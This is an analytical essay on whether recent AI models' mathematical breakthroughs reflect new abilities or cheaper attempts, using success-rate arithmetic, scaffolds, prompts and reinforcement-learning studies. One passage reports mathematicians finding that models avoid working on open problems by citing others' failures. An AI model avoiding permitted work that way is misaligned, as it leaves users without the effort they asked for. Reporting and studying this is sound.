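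The weakest premise is that Ma's reproduction suggests a control would have succeeded. Ma had help, and nobody has counted the failed attempts. Suppose GPT-5.5 Pro succeeds 2% of the time on OpenAI's original prompt, and the internal model succeeds 50% of the time. If fifty people each tried GPT-5.5 Pro once with that prompt, there would be a 64% chance of at least one reproduction. Yet a control of twenty runs would have a 67% chance of failing every time, while the internal model would almost certainly succeed at least once in twenty. A reproduction is therefore compatible with a large improvement, and Noam Brown made a similar point in reply at the time.

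This objection does not refute Hoel's conclusion that, without a control, the disproof alone does not show a gain. That conclusion depends only on the first three premises. The reproduction was meant to support the stronger claim that the gain was probably small, but one success with help is too little evidence for that.

A difference can sometimes be shown without a formal control. When a result goes far beyond anything earlier models or people have managed, their long record of failure can serve as an informal one. The clearest example in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver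 at the edges that narrows further up the strip. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues report that the result has a Lean proof and that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check.

Neglect can't explain this result, but a larger compute budget might. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and people with access to GPT-5.5 Pro had good reason to try it on related questions. The problem was also not an easy one that experts had overlooked. However, OpenAI stated that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more compute than the three-hour average.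 Few outsiders could have given an earlier model a comparable budget, so past failures are weak evidence of what such a model would have done with one.

### Whether the results speak for themselves

Many mathematicians were impressed in October without seeing a control. Tim Santens wrote in the collection published by Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved it would instantly receive a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the release shocked even the most adamant sceptics of AI in mathematics. These reactions are good evidence of how hard the theorems seemed, but only indirect evidence about earlier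 models, because most of these mathematicians had presumably not tried those models on the same problems.

Some people think the comparison hardly matters. One reader of Marcus said that "results are results", and that if nobody would have obtained them without AI, how to describe what the AI did is academic. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that AI is useful to mathematics, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether to expect more from the next model than from the last.

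The best reply starts from a question Hoel asked in May: if existing models were very close to making such discoveries, why weren't many more problems being solved? GPT-5.5 Pro was on sale, and solving an old open problem would have made any of its users well known. They did have some successes. By August, according to Tao, the catalogue of Erdős problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, though experts had not checked many of them. In October, OpenAI's new model then produced hundreds of results across most areas of mathematics, usually from one prompt and at a price many university departments could afford. If GPT-5.5 Pro could have done the same, its users had months to show it. The simplest explanation for why they didn't is that the new model is much better.

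This argument is persuasive for famous problems, which many people were probably trying already. It is weaker for the rest of the list, because hardly anyone outside an AI company works through thousands of problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, posing all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and someone would then have had to check the proofs. GPT-5.5 Pro may have been able to solve many of the less famous problems that nobody had asked it to try.

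A control could separate these possibilities with a random sample of 200 of the 4,000 problems. At its yield of 9.3%, the new model would solve about 19 of them. An earlier model with a yield of 5% would solve about ten, and one with a yield of 0.1% would most likely solve none. At the October prices, one attempt at each problem in the sample would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. Outsiders could run the earlier model if they had the full list of problems, but TechSpot notes that they have no access to the new one, so only OpenAI could run both under the same conditions.

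## The case that a newer model makes the same proof likelier and cheaper

OpenAI plotted success rates on the unit distance problem after verifying the disproof. The accompanying text describes a study of "the success rate of our models on this problem" at varying amounts of test-time compute, but doesn't name the models or give any rates.

Noam Brown also describes a model's ability as a curve, in which the success rate rises with the compute the model uses to answer, and a better model shifts the curve. Replying to Ma's reproduction, Brown called this shift the real impact of the discovery, according to a paraphrase in The Intrinsic Perspective. Brown also considers the usual grids of benchmark scores broken because a model's score now depends on how much compute it uses, according to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, which summarises an interview about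 one of Brown's essays. Brown wants evaluators to plot performance against test-time compute instead.

If Brown is right, the new model is still an improvement even though Ma succeeded with GPT-5.5 Pro. An earlier model with a lower success curve will still solve the problem occasionally, as long as that curve is above zero.

### Two ways to compare curves

A graph for a single problem can plot the chance of a correct proof against the money spent on compute, with each step on the horizontal axis ten times the last. Each model has its own rising curve.

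We can compare two models by their success rates at the same budget, or by how much each costs to reach the same success rate. A graph of success rate against budget shows both. If the newer model's curve is the earlier one moved to the left, the newer model does the same things for less money. But the earlier model's curve may flatten out at a low success rate while the newer one's keeps rising. The newer model can then reach success rates that the earlier one can't reach at any budget.

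Users can also move along a curve without changing models. Ma's reproduction with GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is evidence about the expensive end of GPT-5.5's curve, but only weak evidence about the cheap end. Comparing GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's internal model would also require knowing how much compute the original disproof used.

When the extra money pays for repeated independent attempts, it is hard to separate what a model can prove from what the proof costs. If each attempt has a small chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on the product pk. A model with a tenth of another's success rate therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of finding a proof. As long as someone can recognise a correct proof, any model with a success rate above zero will eventually produce one, so such models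 differ only in how much it costs to get it.

If each attempt costs $100 and one in a billion succeeds, a proof costs about $100 billion on average. The model is then unable to prove the theorem for any practical purpose, even though its chance of success is above zero.

### What a proof costs

Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. The first attempt costs c whatever happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start, facing the same expected cost as before. If E is the expected cost of a first success, then

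E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p.

In an invented example, an earlier model succeeds in 1% of attempts at $100 each, so a proof costs $10,000 on average. A newer model succeeds in 40% of attempts at $200 each, so a proof costs $500 on average. Both models can prove the theorem, but a proof from the newer one costs a twentieth as much, even though each attempt costs twice as much.

The average cost doesn't show how unpredictable the earlier model is. After spending the expected $10,000 on a hundred attempts, a user still has a 37% chance of having no proof. A 95% chance of getting one requires about 300 attempts, or $30,000, with the earlier model, compared with six attempts, or $1,200, with the newer one.

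Someone also has to check the attempts, and if each check costs v, the expected cost per proof becomes (c + v)/p. If an expert charges $500 to read each attempt, a proof costs $60,000 with the earlier model and $1,750 with the newer one, a 34-fold difference. Checking widens the gap because the earlier model produces many more failed attempts to read. For a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which a computer can check almost for free, the gap would stay at about 20-fold.

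An automatic grader can reduce the number of proofs people have to read, but its mistakes matter far more for the earlier model. Suppose the grader accepts every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones. The earlier model produces 99 wrong proofs for each correct one, so the grader accepts about two wrong proofs for every correct one. An accepted proof therefore has a 34% chance of being correct if it came from the earlier model, compared with 97% if it came from the newer one. A higher success rate makes each accepted proof more likely to be correct, as well as cheaper to obtain.

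The same arithmetic gives a rough price for OpenAI's October results, including failed attempts. If OpenAI made one attempt at each of the roughly 4,000 problems, at $100 to $1,000 per attempt, then each of the 372 sets of results cost about $1,100 to $11,000, nearly 11 times the price of an attempt. That is still little money for a research result, though the true figure is higher if OpenAI tried some problems more than once.

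### Why "cannot" takes so many failures

Showing that an earlier model cannot find a proof is much harder than showing that it is worse at finding one. After n failures and no success, a statistician can set an upper limit on p by finding the value at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance. Any higher success rate would make the failures still more surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

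p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. To rule out a success rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence takes about 300 failures, and to rule out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The rule also sets a lower limit on the cost of a proof. If p is at most 3/n, then c/p is at least nc/3, which is a third of the money already spent. The table shows both limits, calculated with the exact formula, for attempts that cost $100 each.

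| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Money spent | Lower limit on the expected cost of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,000 | about $390 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $3,000 | about $1,050 |
| 300 | 1% | $30,000 | about $10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $300,000 | about $100,000 |

No number of failures brings the upper limit down to zero, so nobody can establish by running GPT-5.5 Pro that it cannot disprove the conjecture. Even the 3,000 attempts in the last row only show that a proof from this model would probably cost $100,000 or more.

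These limits hold only for the prompt, compute budget and scaffold that produced the failures. Three hundred failures with OpenAI's original prompt would not establish a limit for Ma's prompt.

Showing that the curve has shifted costs far less. In the invented example, twenty attempts with each model would cost $6,000 in total. The newer model would succeed about eight times and the earlier one most likely never. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all eight successes would come from the newer one would be about 1 in 600. That would be convincing evidence of a gain, even though twenty failures are consistent with the earlier model having a success rate as high as 14%. A developer with these results could fairly say that its new model is much better at the problem, but not that the old one was incapable of solving it.

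### The same shift from a better prompt

On a single problem, a better prompt can raise the success rate as much as a better model can. To prove a hard theorem, a model has to find the right idea and then use it to complete the proof. If it finds the idea with probability q and then completes the proof with probability r, its success rate is q times r.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the earlier model finds the idea 2% of the time and then completes the proof 50% of the time, for a success rate of 1%. The newer model finds the idea 50% of the time and then completes the proof 80% of the time, for a success rate of 40%. If a hint raises the earlier model's chance of finding the idea from 2% to 80%, its success rate also becomes 40%, with no change to its weights. Someone who saw only the two 40% rates would conclude that the models were equally good.

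If the newer model gets the hint too, and its chance of finding the idea also rises to 80%, its success rate becomes 64%.

| | Bare prompt | Prompt with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 1% | 40% |
| Newer model | 40% | 64% |
| Newer model's advantage | 40-fold | 1.6-fold |

The newer model is a large improvement for someone who doesn't know where to start, but a modest one for someone who does. Much of the disagreement between Hoel and Brown may come from looking at different columns. Hoel could be right that the models are close with a little help, and Brown could be right that they are far apart without it. Ma's exchange with GPT-5.5 Pro belongs in the right column, and OpenAI's disproof belongs in the left.

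For an open problem the left-hand column matters more, since nobody yet knows which idea works. Hoel's proposed simple program, which has a model pursue all its ideas in turn, could supply some of the help. If it works on many problems, the gain comes from the program, and anyone can have it without waiting for a new model. But pursuing ten ideas takes roughly ten times the compute of pursuing one.

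Results on other problems help separate the two explanations. A hint about number fields of growing degree helps with the unit distance conjecture and a few related problems, but a better model should do better on many unrelated problems, with the same prompt for each.

### Whether a lower price amounts to a new ability

A sceptic can accept all of this arithmetic and still object that a shifted curve shows only a change in price. When a company announces that its AI has solved a famous problem, most people take this to mean that AI can now do something it couldn't do before, not that the same thing used to cost 20 times as much. If only the price changed, the announcement was about efficiency, and Hoel was right that the disproof alone showed no new ability.

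The best test of this objection so far is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The paper compared three successive models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) in the same scaffold. The tests included 12 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics. On these problems, the models could use up to 10 million tokens per run, ten times the usual allowance, and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

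The larger allowance raised success on the FrontierMath problems by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely. As the allowance grew, the success rates of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, leveled off early, while those of the later models generally kept rising. A test at the usual allowance would therefore have understated the difference between the generations.

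McFadyen and colleagues then divided the improvement into three parts. Reach was the share of problems that a model solved in at least two of five runs. Reliability was how often it solved the problems within its reach, and efficiency was how many tokens it needed for a solution. On FrontierMath, later models had clearly greater reach and reliability, but their efficiency did not clearly change. The pattern was similar in the study's other fields, which included software engineering and cybersecurity. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, while efficiency improved on only four.

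This is weaker evidence than it looks that newer models do more than lower the price, because reach in this sense depends heavily on the success rate. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has about a 0.1% chance of solving a problem at least twice in five runs, whereas one that succeeds in 40% of runs has a 66% chance. The study would almost always have recorded the earlier model in the invented example as unable to solve the problem, and would usually have recorded the newer one as able. A gain in reach over five runs may therefore be only a fall in price, which would be apparent over 500 runs.

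The finding on efficiency is also compatible with a large fall in price, because it covers only the tokens used in successful runs, and users pay for failed runs too. Suppose a successful run uses 1 million tokens and a failed one uses the full 10 million. At a 20% success rate, a user can expect four failures before each success, so a solution takes 41 million tokens on average. At 80%, it takes 3.5 million. If the price per token is the same, the cost of a solution falls almost 12-fold, even though successful runs are no shorter.

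The early flattening of the older models' curves is better evidence that the models differ in which problems they can solve. If they had differed only in price, the older models' curves should have kept climbing as the allowance grew. But this evidence comes from only 12 problems and a few runs of each. FrontierMath problems also have known answers that a program can check, and the models in the study predate both GPT-5.5 and the internal model of May 2026. The study supports the view that recent generations differ in more than price, but it doesn't show that these two models do.

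The other reply to the sceptic is that a large enough fall in price has much the same effect as a new ability. In the invented example, a mathematician with $1,000 to spend on a problem could buy ten attempts with the earlier model, for a 10% chance of a proof, or five with the newer model, for a 92% chance. Spending $100,000 across a hundred such problems would produce about ten proofs with the earlier model and 92 with the newer one. Few people would pay $10,000 to solve a minor problem that only a few specialists care about, but many departments could afford $500.

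This also suggests an answer to Hoel's question of why existing models weren't solving many more problems. If GPT-5.5 Pro needed a hundred attempts for a typical success, almost nobody would have paid for them all and read the results. A newer model that succeeds on every second or third attempt would then seem like a sudden advance, even though its predecessor could have found many of the same proofs if someone had paid for enough attempts.

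Prices fall quickly enough for this to matter. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, and 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics. Costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for it, so cheaper answers don't always mean a better model.

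Lower prices help only with proofs that were already close to affordable. If proofs become 20 times cheaper, someone may well pay for one that used to cost $200,000 and now costs $10,000, but one that falls from $100 billion to $5 billion stays unproved. The number of theorems a better model adds therefore depends on how many cost just more than people are willing to pay. Frontier research is also expensive even as older abilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art benchmark runs can cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem. An earlier model's success rate on such problems could be so low that it would hardly matter whether a proof was enormously expensive or beyond the model's ability.

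## The case that released models hold ability nobody has drawn out

A proof can also become cheaper without a new model if people find a better way to get it from the models they have. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Sholto Douglas took the Claude Mythos result as a sign of overhang, or unused ability, in existing models. If Douglas is right, the known reproductions are a small sample of what these models could prove if someone asked.

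A year earlier, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had described Douglas as scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Douglas therefore knows firsthand how such models are trained, but the remark also suited Anthropic because it made a rival's breakthrough look less special. Mythos was not on public sale either, so public models make a better test. If they have a lot of unused ability, the same weights should do much better when only the prompt, the scaffold or the number of attempts changes.

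### Loops of solving and checking

The clearest early example comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that call for full proofs. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% of the marks, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) ran each model separately in a loop of solving, checking and correcting, and each solved five of the six problems.

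In the loop, the model writes a solution and then gets a fresh allowance of tokens to improve it. A second prompt has the same model act as a strict grader and list every error and gap. Because graders also raise false alarms, the model reviews the list before it corrects the solution and submits it again. The loop accepts a solution that passes the check five times in a row. If serious errors persist for ten rounds, it discards the solution and starts again.

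Repeated correction can produce mostly correct proofs even when each round fixes only a small share of the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of first drafts are right and each round repairs a wrong draft 20% of the time. After ten rounds, about 90% of the drafts will be right if the grader leaves the correct ones alone. MathArena's figures already included some extra compute, because it had each model write 32 answers and pick its own best. The loop's advantage therefore came from more than repeated tries.

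The first version of the work used only Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it hints to try induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. Huang and Yang later solved the same number of problems without the hints. They conclude that the models already had "latent capabilities" that the loop turned into rigorous proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so they can't have learned the solutions in training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced strong results on the same problems with their own systems, so a public model in a good scaffold did about as well as some of the most advanced systems of that summer. But these were contest problems, and the organisers knew they had fairly short solutions.

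Google researchers have since built a much larger scaffold for research problems, which Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stellar Colosseum*. Many copies of a model propose strategies for a proof, and other copies check them for counterexamples, circular arguments and missing assumptions. Further copies each read a random handful of strategies, along with the objections, and merge them into better ones until a single strategy remains. When the plan is concrete enough, the system divides it into sections, works on independent sections in parallel and reviews the assembled proof. If the proof is rejected, the system repairs it, or returns to the search for strategies if the plan was at fault.

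Lin and colleagues tested it on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from leading conferences in theoretical computer science. An automatic grader with access to the published proofs marked the answers.

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run directly | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink, run directly | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro, run directly | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Colosseum scaffold | 54.0% |
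| Gemini 3.7 Flash in the Colosseum scaffold | 55.0% |
| The better of the two Colosseum proofs, as chosen by model critiques | 71.0% |
| The better of the two Colosseum proofs, if the choice were always right | 77.3% |

The Colosseum scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3% to 54.0% without changing its weights, but it also used far more compute. In this test, a single search for strategies produced 62 original and merged strategies, and a critic reviewed most or all of them, so the search took roughly 120 calls before the model wrote any of the proof. DeepThink, Google's own setting for longer thinking, reached almost the same score, so the extra compute may matter more than Colosseum's design. Without the scaffold, GPT-5.6 Pro beat both single Colosseum runs, which suggests that a better model can still help more than a better way of using a weaker one.

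Lin and colleagues also tried the unit distance problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft that had the same central structure as OpenAI's disproof and tried to prove the same fixed gain in the exponent. Google had released the model in February 2026, so neither its training nor a web search can have supplied the answer. In that respect, the run is better evidence than Ma's exchange with GPT-5.5 Pro. However, Lin and colleagues already knew the answer, they don't make clear whether the prompt revealed that the conjecture was false, and they mention no expert check of the draft.

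New theorems are better evidence of unused ability than reproductions, because nobody could have supplied the answer. Colosseum contributed to five. One is about how few rows of a large table of numbers are needed to find a good, simpler approximation of the whole table. The previous bound on the number of rows grew in proportion to 1/ε^p, where ε is the permitted error and p is a number above 2 that sets how heavily large errors count. Colosseum's proof reduced this to 1/ε². With p = 4 and an error of 1%, that factor falls from 100 million to 10,000. The improvement came from a more careful analysis of a known sampling method.

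The second batch of First Proof, the test with unpublished solutions, gives a smaller comparison. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five of the ten problems, according to Scientific American. A scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built on the same model, solved six or seven. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, described what such scaffolds do as "making the AI persist". But when the model got stuck, it could also consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini, so some of the gain may have come from those models, and a difference of about two problems in ten could be luck.

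### A prompt that ruled out giving up

Users can also tell a model in the prompt to keep trying. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Sol Ultra is a setting in which OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, runs several agents at once. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. It holds that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two.

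OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long. Mathematicians already knew that they only had to consider graphs with three edges at each point. They also knew how to label the edges of such a graph with non-zero strings of three bits, such as 011, so that the three labels at each point add to zero (adding bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0). The proof gives each edge a pair of strings that differ by the edge's label. The aim is for each string to appear on either none or two of the three edges at every point. The edges that carry a given string then form separate cycles, and each edge lies on exactly two cycles because it carries two strings.

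Around a single point, such pairs are easy to find. If the labels are x, y and x + y, the pairs {0, x}, {x, x + y} and {0, x + y} work, and they still work if you add the same string to every entry. But the pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge may differ, and making them agree everywhere means solving a system of linear equations. The last step shows that any obstruction to a solution would be counted twice, once at each end of an edge, and so cancel to zero.

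The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He traced its core ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI had not cited. He suggested that a person might have tried the natural labelling, seen the linear algebra fail and given up, whereas an AI keeps trying small variations.

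OpenAI designed its prompt to produce that behaviour. *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* states the problem precisely and tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It rules out partial results, reductions to other unproved conjectures and explanations of why the problem is hard. The model may look up standard theorems, but it may not search for a solution or answer that the conjecture is open. It must also "spend at least 8 hours on this before even thinking of returning". The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder, though 64 agents can do up to 64 hours of work in that time.

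Most of the prompt is about managing those agents, up to 64 of which could work at once. The model was to start them on very different approaches and keep most of them from knowing which approach was currently the favourite. If a route depended on a missing lemma as hard as the conjecture, the model was to mark that route as blocked until a new mechanism was proposed. Adversarial agents had to check every candidate proof for specific mistakes, such as treating a closed path that repeats an edge as a cycle.

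Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid working on an open problem by citing other people's failures to solve it. If Sutherland is right, ordinary prompts understate what a model can do, and its failures with them are poor evidence of what it could do with a better prompt.

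However, the proof does not show how much this prompt helped. OpenAI's paper and prompt document include no run without the encouragement, and the new model, the 64 agents or the assurance that a proof existed could have contributed as much to the success. Running GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the bare conjecture, and giving GPT-5.5 the full prompt and the same number of agents, would help separate these causes. If GPT-5.5 succeeded, that would be direct evidence of an overhang in the earlier model.

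The exact prompt does not seem to have been essential. *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (2026) gives a separate proof, obtained in the same week with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a four-stage strategy that the author wrote. The proof starts from a stronger known theorem about labels and uses combinatorial arguments instead of linear algebra. *Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (2026) describes research that reused OpenAI's prompt as a template with only five or six agents, and suggests that explicitly asking for agents is becoming obsolete as models grow more autonomous. If so, newer models may seem to have new abilities partly because they now do unprompted what users once had to request.

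### Problems that nobody had posed to a model

Reproductions start from problems that an AI has already solved, so they can't show how many other problems AI could solve. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead took a random sample of 200 conjectures from mathematics papers, most of which had appeared since February 2026. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol each conjecture, the paper it came from and a simple request to prove or refute it. They then gave the unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, along with the failed attempts, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

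| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples | Median cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed an answer to 41% of the conjectures for about a dollar each. If most of these answers are right, mathematicians are publishing many questions that a model already on sale could settle in one attempt. Jenne and colleagues turned off web search for a second round, because some responses seemed to review the literature more than they tried to solve the problem, and the model proposed 26 more answers. Turning off search is a small example of elicitation, though the second round also had more test-time compute and the earlier attempt to build on.

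No experts checked the answers. Jenne and colleagues had a new instance of the same model review each one, and 84% passed. Some of the answers that passed settled little of interest. The reviewing model classed about 60% of the passing counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Others exploited careless wording in the conjecture. One refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude. The sample is therefore good evidence that models can settle many published conjectures as written, but weaker evidence that they can settle the questions their authors meant to ask.

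In July, the same model helped solve a problem that experts had cared about. The question was whether an efficient form of unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states so that nobody can split a secret message into two usable copies, could be secure without extra assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before. This time, Ragavan had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai gave the problem to the same model through a scaffold built at UCLA. The two teams submitted their papers three hours apart, according to Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*.

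Two different ways of using the model worked, so the result probably did not depend on one lucky prompt. But the model had been public for only a few weeks, so the case provides little evidence about older ones. It may also show how quickly experts find a model's unused ability once they look for it. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first see whether GPT can solve it.

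### Ability before and after reinforcement learning

Repeated sampling is another way to look for hidden ability. It can help test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If training mostly adds reliability, an older model may often be able to produce a newer model's proofs with enough attempts.

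*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared open base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

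An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose that the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training rewards whatever leads to right answers, which is mostly work on A. The trained model solves A 90% of the time, but its answers have become less varied and it now solves B only 0.1% of the time. Averaging pass@k over the two problems gives these figures:

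| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The two models' curves cross at nine attempts. The trained model is far more useful if you can make only one attempt, but the base model solves more problems if you can make a hundred and recognise the right answers.

One reply is that the training in these experiments was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning on a small model for more than 2,000 steps, using a wide range of tasks that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Short training may therefore mainly make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer and broader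 training may extend what it can do. The large developers train for much longer than most academic groups can, so the *ProRL* result may be closer to their case.

Another reply is that most of the mathematics tests check only the final answer, which a model with many attempts can get right by luck. Answers in the American contest AIME, a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model that could narrow the answer down to 20 plausible values, but not choose among them, would guess it at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time.

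In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model they examined stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even with very large numbers of attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces its own errors. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning for some of the hardest problems by hand, and found that the base models had usually produced at least one valid solution. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' result, though it could well change the number of attempts at which the base models overtake the trained ones.

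A complete proof is much harder to guess than a number. If a proof needs ten steps and a model has to guess each from ten plausible options, it will get all ten right only once in 10 billion attempts. An earlier model that produces a full disproof of the unit distance conjecture has therefore almost certainly done more than guess. Counterexamples are a special case, because a polynomial map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture does so even if the model guessed it. But there are so many possible maps that blind guessing would be hopeless.

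These studies used small open models on problems with known answers, and compared each model with the one it was trained from. GPT-5.5 has already been through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not said whether its internal model of May 2026 started from the same base. The studies make it plausible that newer models are better partly because they reliably find proofs that earlier models could find occasionally, but they can't show how much of the advantage this explains.

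### Recognising the correct attempt

Occasional success over many samples is not enough to show that a model has an unused ability to do mathematics, because even a program that types random letters has a success rate above zero on every theorem with a finite proof. If a model produces a correct proof once in a million samples, that proof is useful only if something can pick it out. The ability to prove theorems therefore includes the ability to check proofs, which a pass@k figure does not measure if it assumes a perfect judge.

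A grader's mistakes matter more when correct proofs are rarer. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, about half of the proofs the grader accepts will be wrong, even if the grader accepts only one bad proof in a million. If the grader accepts one bad proof in a thousand, an expert would have to read about a thousand wrong proofs for each correct one.

The Colosseum results show how much checking matters. Its two runs on TCS-Bench, one with each Gemini model, together solved 232 of the 300 theorems, but the better run alone solved only 165. When Lin and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier to choose between the two proofs of each theorem, the system got about 194 right. With eight critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash, it got 213. Both methods chose from the same proofs, so the gain of about 19 theorems came from better checking alone.

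This is a partial answer to the objection, because the checkers were released models too. If one public model can find a proof and another can pick it out, the two together have an ability that a scaffold can draw out. But the critiques rated a correct proof above an incorrect one only about 90% of the time. That accuracy is very useful when around half of the proofs are right but nearly useless when only one in a million is, and research problems are often closer to the second case. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at the first batch of First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, and it relied partly on human judgement to choose which attempts to present.

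Machine-checked proofs are a stronger answer. Lean's kernel hardly ever accepts a wrong proof, however many it receives, so a developer can generate a million candidates and keep the one that passes. Google DeepMind's agent worked this way on its 353 Erdős statements, and OpenAI published Lean versions of all ten results it announced in August, according to Willison. With such a checker, even a very low success rate counts as a real ability, because a developer can pay for enough attempts to get a proof. At a dollar per attempt, a proof that appears once in a million samples costs about a million dollars.

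The model must then write its proof in Lean, which is often much more work than writing for a human reader. OpenAI's Sol model took weeks of guided work to write the full Lean version of the unit distance disproof. Nobody could repeat that for a million candidates, most of them wrong. Machine checking is therefore most likely to uncover hidden ability where the formal version is short or the answer is easy to compute with, as with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended question, since Lean would accept the trivial group just as Jenne and colleagues' reviewing model did.

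## How much it helps to know that the answer exists

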